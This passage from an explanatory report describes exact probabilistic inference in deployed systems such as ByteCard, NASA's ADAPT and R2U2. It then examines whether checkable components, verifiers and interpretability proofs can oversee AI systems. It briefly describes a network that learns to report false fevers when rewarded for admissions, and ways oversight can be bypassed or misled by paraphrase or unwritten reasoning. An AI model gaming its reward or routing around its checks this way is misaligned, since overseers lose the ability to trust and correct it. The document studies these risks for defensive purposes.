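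Han and colleagues also considered DeepDB, which uses sum-product networks, an older name for a kind of probabilistic circuit. DeepDB took 78 to 145 minutes to train on each data set and produced models of 43 to 201 megabytes, while FactorJoin took 7 to 13 minutes and needed less than 5 megabytes. They attribute most of the difference to the fact that DeepDB models joined tables together. The simpler trees were much faster to train, much smaller, and accurate enough for ByteHouse.

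On one of three test workloads, ByteCard reduced the 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of queries finish, by about 30%. The paper says "up to" 30% in one place and "at least" 30% in another. The gain comes from better query plans. All the estimators can contribute to these plans, so only part of the gain is due to the exact networks. Han and colleagues do not report how long a single estimate takes.

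ByteCard's row-count estimates are much better than those from ByteHouse's traditional methods but can still be far off. The 99th-percentile error was a factor of at least a million on every data set with the traditional methods, and about 7,500 at most with ByteCard. Some of ByteCard's error probably comes from joins, where it computes only a bound, and some from the single-table networks, which assume that the dependencies between columns form a tree, though in real data they do not.

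ByteDance tests the single-table models with a monitoring program that generates queries, runs them to get the true counts, and compares these with the estimates. If a model's errors stay too large after several attempts, ByteHouse goes back to its traditional estimator for that table. The program does not test join estimates, because computing the true sizes would take too many resources. Before loading a network, ByteCard checks that it is not too large and that its graph has no cycles.

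ByteDance mainly needs to know whether a network matches the data, so testing suits it better than exact audit queries would. Mistakes also do fairly little harm, since a bad estimate makes a database query slower but does not change its result.

### ADAPT: diagnosing a power system

NASA's Advanced Diagnostics and Prognostics Testbed (ADAPT) is an electrical power system in a laboratory at the Ames Research Center in California. It resembles the power systems in aircraft and spacecraft. Three batteries power lamps, fans and pumps through relays and circuit breakers. Researchers can break parts of the system on purpose to test whether a program finds the fault.

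*Probabilistic Model-Based Diagnosis* (Mengshoel, Chavira and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that does this with a Bayesian network. An engineer lists the system's parts, giving each one's type, its probability of failure and the part that feeds it. For example, Breaker1 might be listed as a circuit breaker that fails with probability 0.0005 and gets its power from Wire1. This information usually comes from wiring diagrams and hardware manuals, and the engineer does not need to know anything about Bayesian networks.

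A second program turns the list into a network. For each relay, it creates six variables:

- whether the relay is healthy, stuck open or stuck closed
- whether its last command was to open or close
- whether it is actually closed
- whether a closed path connects it to a battery
- whether a closed path connects it to a load, such as a lamp
- whether current flows through it, which requires both paths

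Each simple sensor adds two variables, one for its health and one for its reading. The program then removes variables that cannot affect the diagnosis.

The resulting network has 503 variables and 579 edges. A tree with 503 variables would have 502 edges, so the network is only a little more connected than a tree. A compiler turns it into a circuit by recording the steps of variable elimination, as described earlier. *Developing Large-Scale Bayesian Networks by Composition*, a 2009 paper by Mengshoel, Poll and Kurtoglu, gives the circuit's size as 4,557 nodes.

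The 2010 study timed three exact methods on 200 simulated sets of readings, using an ordinary PC. One method, the join tree, stores a table for each bag of a tree decomposition and passes results between neighbouring bags.

| Query | Method | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable state of all variables | Circuit | 0.26 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Most probable state of all variables | Variable elimination | 20 ms | 40 ms |
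| Marginals for all variables | Circuit | 0.79 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Marginals for all variables | Join tree | 11 ms | 65 ms |

All three methods are quick by everyday standards, but on-board computers have limited processing power and strict schedules. *Diagnosing Faults in Electrical Power Systems of Spacecraft and Aircraft* (Mengshoel, Darwiche and colleagues, 2008) explains that each task in a real-time operating system must have a declared maximum running time. For many inference methods, that maximum is unknown. It is much easier to find for a circuit, because the program does the same additions and multiplications whatever the sensor readings are. The circuit's longest run still took about ten times as long as the average, probably because of other activity on the PC.

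An operator would ask for the most probable combination of faults with everything else summed out, which is a partial MAP query. The program instead computes the exact most probable joint state of all the variables and reports the part that concerns health. The two answers agree if the commands and the health of the parts determine everything else, because there is then nothing left to sum over. This is true of the relays and simple sensors described above.

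### Exact answers and wrong diagnoses

In tests on the real equipment, the diagnosis matched the inserted faults in 10 of 16 scenarios and was partly right in the other six. The count of 10 may be too high, because in one of those scenarios the researchers disabled the sensor that reports a relay's position, but the listed diagnosis is that the relay itself was stuck.

In two of the partial matches, the program missed a fault even though its calculation was exact. In one, the researchers jammed a relay open and also made a fan's speed sensor read zero. The jammed relay cut the fan's power, so a healthy sensor would also have read zero. If each fault has a prior probability of 0.0005, the one-fault explanation is about 2,000 times as probable as the two-fault explanation. The program correctly chose the more probable explanation and so missed the sensor fault.

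In the other scenario, a light bulb failed but stayed warm. The network recorded only whether the temperature was above a threshold, so the bulb seemed to be on. A second bulb's temperature sensor had also failed and read low, and the program wrongly diagnosed the second bulb as broken. The first bulb's falling temperature would have indicated the right diagnosis, but the network had no variable for changes over time.

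The same approach did well against other diagnostic programs in a 2009 international competition that tested them on ADAPT. The NASA team entered ProADAPT, a program based on its ProDiagnose algorithm. ProADAPT came first among nine entries on the easier of two problems, scoring 72.8 to the runner-up's 59.9. On the harder problem, which had 120 scenarios with up to three faults in each, it came first among six entries but by a much smaller margin.

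| Harder problem, 2009 | ProADAPT | Runner-up (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 7.3% | 32.6% |
| Missed fault rate | 13.9% | 5.2% |
| Average time to detect a fault | 6.0 s | 3.9 s |
| Average processor time | 3.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Overall score | 83.2 | 81.5 |

ProADAPT won mainly by raising few false alarms. It missed more faults than the runner-up, the Stanford program, and took longer to detect the ones it caught, so an operator who worried most about missed faults might have preferred the Stanford program. ProADAPT also used more processor time, even though one evaluation of a circuit takes less than a millisecond. The measured time presumably covers a whole scenario, with many evaluations and other processing.

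ProDiagnose performed best in three of the four industrial competitions across 2009 and 2010, according to *Integrating Probabilistic Reasoning and Statistical Quality Control Techniques for Fault Diagnosis*. Networks with only a few values per variable can overlook small or gradual faults, a weakness the paper also addresses. For example, if a voltage sensor always reads 0.2 volts too high and the network reacts only to errors of at least one volt, it never detects the fault.

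The remedy is CUSUM, a method from factory quality control that adds up the deviations over time. In a simple version, the total for this sensor reaches one volt after five readings, and the program can then send the network a signal that something has changed. In one experiment, this raised detection accuracy from 46% to 92%. CUSUM is ordinary statistics done outside the circuit, and the circuit's answer depends on how well it works.

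The approach also scaled well to larger power systems. The 2009 paper on composition generated networks for 24 designs with one to six batteries and one to four groups of loads. The networks grew from 223 variables for the smallest design to 1,018 for the largest, and the circuits grew from 1,878 to 15,977 nodes. No network had more than 1.17 edges per variable. Networks for engineered systems tend to be close to trees because each sensor reading usually depends on only a few parts.

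The ADAPT program finds faults in a power system. Its developers described it in 2008 as an operational prototype and tested it by inserting faults and checking the results. The published tests covered only selected scenarios and simulated readings, but an auditor could use the same circuit to determine which single faults would ever lead the program to report a healthy part as faulty.

### R2U2: a monitor for unmanned aircraft

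R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) monitors an aircraft's sensors and software for signs of trouble. One part of the program continuously checks rules about time, such as "after the nose pitches up, the aircraft should climb within five seconds". It passes the results to small Bayesian networks, which estimate the most likely cause of any violation (Schumann, Moosbrugger and Rozier, 2016, *Runtime Analysis with R2U2*).

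In one example, a drone has a barometric altimeter, a laser altimeter and a set of motion sensors. The readings are too noisy to compare directly, so the program reduces each to "climbing" or "descending". If the two altimeters disagree, a six-variable network estimates which one has failed, taking into account that laser altimeters fail more often.

As with ADAPT, the developers compile the networks into circuits so that each calculation has a known time limit. They also wanted to avoid changing the flight software, since changing certified software can require recertifying it. R2U2 therefore receives data through a read-only connection and can run on its own hardware. For their experiments, Schumann and colleagues used a credit-card-sized computer with a reconfigurable chip. They demonstrated the system on an "iron bird", a bench setup with real flight electronics but no aircraft.

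An earlier paper, *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management* (2015), tested the approach on flight data from NASA's Swift unmanned aircraft. The developers also simulated an attempt to hijack a drone by radio. As suspicious commands arrived, the network's computed probability of an attack rose from about 0.03 to 0.98. The calculation was exact, but it used probabilities that the developers had set mainly by educated guess. None of these tests clearly had the Bayesian networks running on board an aircraft in flight.

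Other groups have since adopted R2U2. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier installed it on the main computer of CySat-I, a small satellite built at Iowa State University. Hertz, Luppen and Rozier (2021), in *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System*, ran it on recorded data from a rocket flight that ended in an accident, and concluded that it would have prevented the accident if it had been on board. R2U2's developers also report that NASA's Lunar Gateway team selected it for operational use. But users can install R2U2's timing rules without its Bayesian networks, so these projects do not show that exact probabilistic inference has run in flight.

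### Family trees and medical diagnosis

Genetics has one of the longest records of exact inference. Suppose a healthy woman has a brother with a recessive disease, which affects only people who inherit a faulty gene copy from both parents. Her parents are healthy, so each must carry one faulty copy. Of the four equally likely combinations she could have inherited, her good health rules out one, and two of the remaining three make her a carrier. If her partner has a 1 in 25 chance of being a carrier, the risk for their first child is

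2/3 × 1/25 × 1/4 = 1/150, or about 0.67%.

If that child is healthy, it becomes slightly less likely that both parents are carriers, and the risk for a second child falls to about 0.50%.

In 1971, Robert Elston and John Stewart published a method for doing such calculations on large families. It sums over the possible genes of one relative at a time, much as variable elimination does, and genetics programs have long used versions of it. The family tree determines the structure of the network, and the laws of inheritance supply most of the probabilities. For one gene and a family without intermarriage, the treewidth is only 2. Forensic scientists face a related problem when they compare DNA from human remains with that of a missing person's relatives, because they have to sum over the genes the missing person could have had.

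Considering many genes together is much harder. With three possible combinations per gene, ten genes give each person 59,049 possibilities, and a table for two parents and a child needs about 2 × 10^14 entries.

Exact inference can become difficult sooner in medical diagnosis, because many diseases share symptoms. In 1991, Michael Shwe and colleagues built a network with more than 500 diseases and about 4,000 findings, and estimated its probabilities by sampling. The 2008 paper on ADAPT cites this work as evidence that inference can be difficult even on fairly small networks from real applications.

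### What the successful cases have in common

The working systems all have a fixed list of variables with limited dependence among them. For ADAPT and for family trees, people knew the structure in advance. ByteCard had to learn its tree structures from data, and it succeeded because even a rough model of the dependence between columns was far better than treating them as independent.

Time also mattered. ByteHouse needs an estimate before a query can start, and a program on a spacecraft has to finish within its time slot. In both cases, the developers could do the slow work of training or compiling a model beforehand and then use the result many times.

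These systems could also tolerate mistakes, so their developers did not have to prove that the exact component would always be right. ByteHouse can return to its old estimator, and R2U2 only reads data, so it cannot directly disturb the flight software. An exact component that could block an AI system's actions would have to meet a higher standard, because a wrong answer could stop useful work or let a harmful action through.

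No frontier AI developer is known to use a component of this kind to oversee its models, and no production deployment for AI oversight is known from 2025 or 2026. Recent work combining exact inference with language models, such as the TRACE system for avoiding toxic text, remains at the research stage. A designer of such a component would first have to decide which variables describe a language model's behaviour, because there is no existing structure, such as a wiring diagram or family tree, to take them from.

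## Whether a checkable part makes the whole system checkable

An auditor can prove that the hospital's admissions component never admits a patient when its test input is negative. Suppose the hospital adds a neural network that reads nurses' notes and fills in the component's two inputs, fever and test result. The hospital cares about how the combined system treats patients, but the proof covers only the admissions component.

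### The argument in five premises

The case for building in an exact component rests on these premises:

1. The auditor can state the important requirements as audit queries.
2. The component can answer those queries exactly in an acceptable time.
3. The component decides well enough that the designer can afford to use it.
4. Every action of the system goes through the component.
5. The component's inputs mean what their names suggest.

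If all five hold, checking the component is enough to check the system's decisions.

The first premise holds for "never give this drug with that one" but not for "treat patients with respect". Even a precise query about rates depends on a model of the population. The second premise requires a small circuit with the right structure. The third premise is realistic for forms and tables, where circuits are competitive with neural models, but much less so for free text.

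The fourth premise can fail without anyone noticing. If the network also drafts letters to patients, it could tell someone to stay at home even though the component has just admitted them. A similar problem can arise inside a single model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces some of a language model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, with short programs that a solver can check. Adjusting the rest of the model afterwards could create a new path that bypasses those programs, so the method restricts the adjustment.

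The fifth premise is usually the weakest, because nothing the component calculates from its inputs can confirm that they are true.

### A wrong fever reading

Suppose a patient has a positive test and no fever. With the right inputs, the component would compute a 0.2 probability of infection and not admit the patient. But the nurse wrote "felt feverish at home, 36.8 on arrival", and the network incorrectly records a fever. The component then computes a probability of 0.8 and admits the patient. Its calculation is exact, but the result is wrong for this patient because the input was wrong.

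Suppose the network gets fever wrong for a random 10% of patients and always gets the test result right. It then reports a fever for 74% of infected patients (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26% of uninfected ones. The shares of all patients who are admitted with and without an infection are

infected: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.0666

not infected: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.0234.

The system still admits 9% of patients, so a manager who watches only the admission rate would not notice any change. But 26% of those admitted now have no infection, up from 20%, and the system refuses 33% of infected patients, up from 28%.

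Some guarantees survive a faulty network and others do not.

| Property | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The system never prescribes more than the maximum dose | The component alone |
| It never admits a patient when the test input is negative | The component alone |
| It never admits a patient whose test is negative | The component, and whether the network reads tests correctly |
| At least 80% of admitted patients are infected | All of the above, how the network reads fevers, and the model of the population |

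The first property, like the rule that a note must mention fluids, concerns only the output, so the component can enforce it whatever the network does. The second is just as secure, but the hospital really wants the third.

The proof still helps with the third property. The system can admit a patient with a negative test only if the network misreads the test, so such admissions are at most as common as misreadings. If the hospital compares 10,000 notes with laboratory records and finds no misreading, the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Reading a test result is much easier to check than an admission decision, because the laboratory has the right answer. However, this check can show only that such admissions are rare on similar notes, not that they never happen. To rule them out except when the laboratory's database is wrong, the designer could take the test result directly from that database.

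### The hard thinking may move into the network

A designer can satisfy the constraint with a component that has a single input, "the network recommends admission", and admits the patient whenever that input is 1. Every audit query about this component is easy to answer, but the answers teach an auditor nothing about how the system chooses patients.

Few designers would do this on purpose, but competition pushes them toward it. Neural networks handle text and images better than circuits do, so moving work into the network tends to make the system more accurate. Training can have the same effect. If the hospital rewards the network for admissions, the network may learn to report fevers that patients don't have, and the component will approve those patients as designed. Reasoning shortcuts, in which a network gets the right answers from the wrong concepts, can arise even without such an incentive.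 Adding neural parts inside the circuit carries a related risk. Sidheekh and Natarajan warn that extra operations can "silently break tractability".

The best reply is to restrict the component's inputs to facts that someone can check independently, such as a temperature or a laboratory result. The network then has little room to make the decision itself, and the hospital can measure its errors one input at a time. This works when a decision depends on a short list of such facts, but much less well for an AI agent that writes software. If one of the inputs is "this code is harmless", the network has already made the judgement that the auditor wanted to check. Reading the network's reasoning may not let the auditor check it either, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, as AISI found.

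For such an agent, the component could still enforce limits on actions, such as which files the agent may change or how much money it may spend. These limits are useful, but an agent can do a lot of damage inside the files it is allowed to change.

### Answers without explanations

One objection is that these circuits replace one black box with another. Some of the circuits described earlier have 262,144 hidden states, and larger ones could have millions. Nobody can read circuits that large, and training doesn't label their hidden states.

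As with the huge decision trees discussed earlier, though, exact answers can be useful even when nobody can read the model. They include short reasons for single decisions, such as "the negative test result alone determines this decision". But such a reason doesn't show why the designer or the training data made the test so important, or whether it should be.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a higher standard for explaining a neural network. A valid explanation has to trace a step-by-step causal chain through real parts of the model and make predictions that could turn out false. A good one is also simple, holds up on new data, and is hard to adjust after the fact to fit any result. The list of a circuit's additions and multiplications is a causal chain, but its millions of steps make it far from simple.

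Readable explanations of neural networks can also be unreliable. Researchers often train a replacement network to imitate part of a language model using "features" that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable these features are under paraphrasing. In one example, a small rewording of a sentence about growing a pathogen changed the most active features to ones about workplace culture. An auditor relying on these features would have blocked the original request and approved the reworded one.

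For one replacement network on GPT-2, swapping one word for a synonym left about 8 or 9 of the top 20 features in place in the worst layer. Rephrasing the whole sentence left about two. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2, whose predicted next word changed for 21% of the single-word swaps. Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification to bound how much a replacement network can differ from the original. Training with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90% in one layer, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

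For a yes/no question about a fixed rule, an exact answer from an unreadable circuit is better evidence than a readable explanation that changes when a word is replaced with a synonym. But the circuit is a poor choice for an auditor who doesn't yet know what to ask. The auditor has to suspect that a fever reading matters, for example, before asking the circuit about it, and a good explanation might have given them the idea.

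### Polynomial in an enormous size

A query counts as "tractable" if it takes time polynomial in the size of the model, even if the model is huge. Such a query might multiply two circuits with a billion edges each, which could produce a circuit with 10^18 edges. A machine that does a billion steps per second would need about 32 years for a single pass through it.

In practice, products are often far smaller than this limit, as Vergari and colleagues found in their tests. A designer can also count the edges before deployment and refuse any circuit with more than, say, ten million. A size limit doesn't guarantee that a trained neural network can be verified quickly, because two networks of equal size can take very different amounts of time to verify.

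Limiting a circuit's size reduces its accuracy. Peharz, who argues for circuits, says they offer no "free lunch" and describes the task as finding the best approximation of the data that keeps inference tractable. The objection therefore comes back to the third premise, since a circuit small enough to always answer in time may not decide well enough to be worth using.

### Verifying the neural network directly

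If a program could check the neural network itself, the designer would not need a separate checkable component. A neural-network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden output. It tries either to prove that no input in the range produces that output or to find one that does. This problem is NP-complete for common kinds of network (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, 2025), but verifiers often succeed anyway.

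Most verification tools calculate bounds layer by layer and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. Suppose two units both output the same number x, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that bounds each unit separately can prove only that it lies between −1 and 1. To prove that the result stays below 0.6, the tool can split the range of x in half. Within each half, it can prove that the result is at most 0.5. The leading tools use tighter bounds than this, but in the worst case the number of splits still grows exponentially.

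*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools perform. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months, mostly with an AI coding agent.

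These figures don't mean that a verifier would succeed on 94% of the networks in use, because benchmark designers picked the problems and the teams that entered voted on which ones to include. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. One benchmark tests vision transformers, which are more similar to language models, but these image classifiers have at most 76,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of images correctly. GPT-2 Large, an old language model, is about ten thousand times bigger.

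Designers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this has a drawback similar to that of restricting a model to a circuit. The table shows two image classifiers from the competition. "Provably robust" means that the network classifies an image correctly and a verifier has proved that no change to the image within a small limit (2/255 of the brightness range) alters the answer.

| Network | Correct | Provably robust | Verifier ran out of time |
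|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is slightly more accurate, but the verifier could prove less about it in the 1,000 seconds allowed for each image.

Verifiers can also give wrong results. The winner had one result marked incorrect, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Some of the disagreement comes from rounding, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check, like those Bryant and colleagues use for compiled circuits.

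Checking a neural network this way still leaves other parts of the system unchecked. In one benchmark, whose uses include medical safety, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. For each sentence, the designers draw a box around the numbers for many of its paraphrases, and a verifier checks that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The designers suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger systems. However, nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box.

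A standard verifier also cannot determine how often patients with a positive test have an infection, as a probabilistic circuit can. It can determine whether any input in a range breaks a rule.

### Proofs built from an understanding of the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this understanding to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. A better understanding should allow a shorter proof, because the proof can skip cases that the algorithm treats alike.

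"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The roughly 16.8 million possible lists are few enough to check exhaustively. Each network has a single attention head, which gives larger numbers more weight and mostly copies those with the most weight to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

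Gross and colleagues used their knowledge of how the network combines these weights to prove that many lists need no separate check. For the list 5, 9, 3, 7, for example, they considered simpler lists that have the same maximum, the same last number, and copies of at most one other number from the original, such as 5, 9, 5, 7 and 3, 9, 3, 7. If the network outputs 9 for all of these, it must also output 9 for the original. Shorter proofs use more of the learned algorithm and make worst-case assumptions about whatever they leave out.

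| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the learned algorithm | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The third needs even less computation, but its bound is much weaker, even though the networks are just as accurate.

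The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is small errors that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each off by up to 0.01 in either direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the total error is typically below 0.1. But a proof that doesn't establish their directions has to allow for a total error of 1. In one of the shorter proofs, a standard approximation of a single part of the network reduced the proved accuracy from 63% to almost zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case errors.

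Later work has improved the method without removing this obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) aims to avoid the need for a new handwritten proof for each network. It starts from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary that describes the activity of many layers using a shared set of features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the resulting bounds are somewhat informative for a single layer but uninformative for the whole model. The errors come largely from features that affect the same neuron, so the researchers penalised such overlaps during training. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's benefit in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty.

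Other papers verify smaller claims about larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* checked a three-connection mechanism for closing quotation marks in a modified model the size of GPT-2, over 1,280 prompts. These prompts could all be run one by one, so the example mainly demonstrates the technique. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend observations about where a transformer attends from a single input to every input within a set distance of it.

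All of this work depends on first finding the mechanism. Interpretability researchers call a part of a network that performs some task a "circuit", a term unrelated to probabilistic circuits. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the problem of finding such circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable, including finding the smallest circuit that behaves like the whole network. Many stay intractable even when features such as the network's depth are small, or when an approximate answer would be enough. They also found more modest queries that are tractable.

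These are worst-case results, like those for verification, and search programs do find useful circuits in practice, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that these circuits are typically only approximately optimal. Researchers can also disagree about what they have found, as when two groups studied networks trained on the same algebraic task and gave contradictory explanations that both seemed valid. Compact proofs can be used to compare such explanations, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

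### Who favours built-in structure

Peharz makes the most direct case for building in structure, arguing that circuits can represent a full joint distribution and still answer queries with about as much computation as it takes to run a neural network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* takes a middle position, treating transformers as engineered objects that people can modify to make particular claims easier to check, while leaving most of the model neural.

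The best-known opposing argument is Rich Sutton's in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a problem. The argument doesn't apply directly to a rule such as decomposability, which isn't knowledge about language or medicine. But the results on text and images fit the pattern, since circuits improve as they grow but still trail neural networks. Unlike Peharz, Gross and colleagues leave the network as training produced it and try to shorten the proof.

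Two government programmes fund work on these questions, and neither is limited to tractable circuits. Through Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), DARPA, the US defence research agency, seeks systems that combine symbolic reasoning with learning from data, along with evidence that they are safe and behave predictably. DARPA has also supported research on ordinary neural networks, and Ladner and colleagues thank it among their funders in their report on the verification competition.

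The Safeguarded AI programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check what other AI systems do in a particular field and provide quantitative guarantees of safety. The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, and colleagues described the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. An exact component could make the system easier to verify, but someone would still have to show that the model of the world is right.
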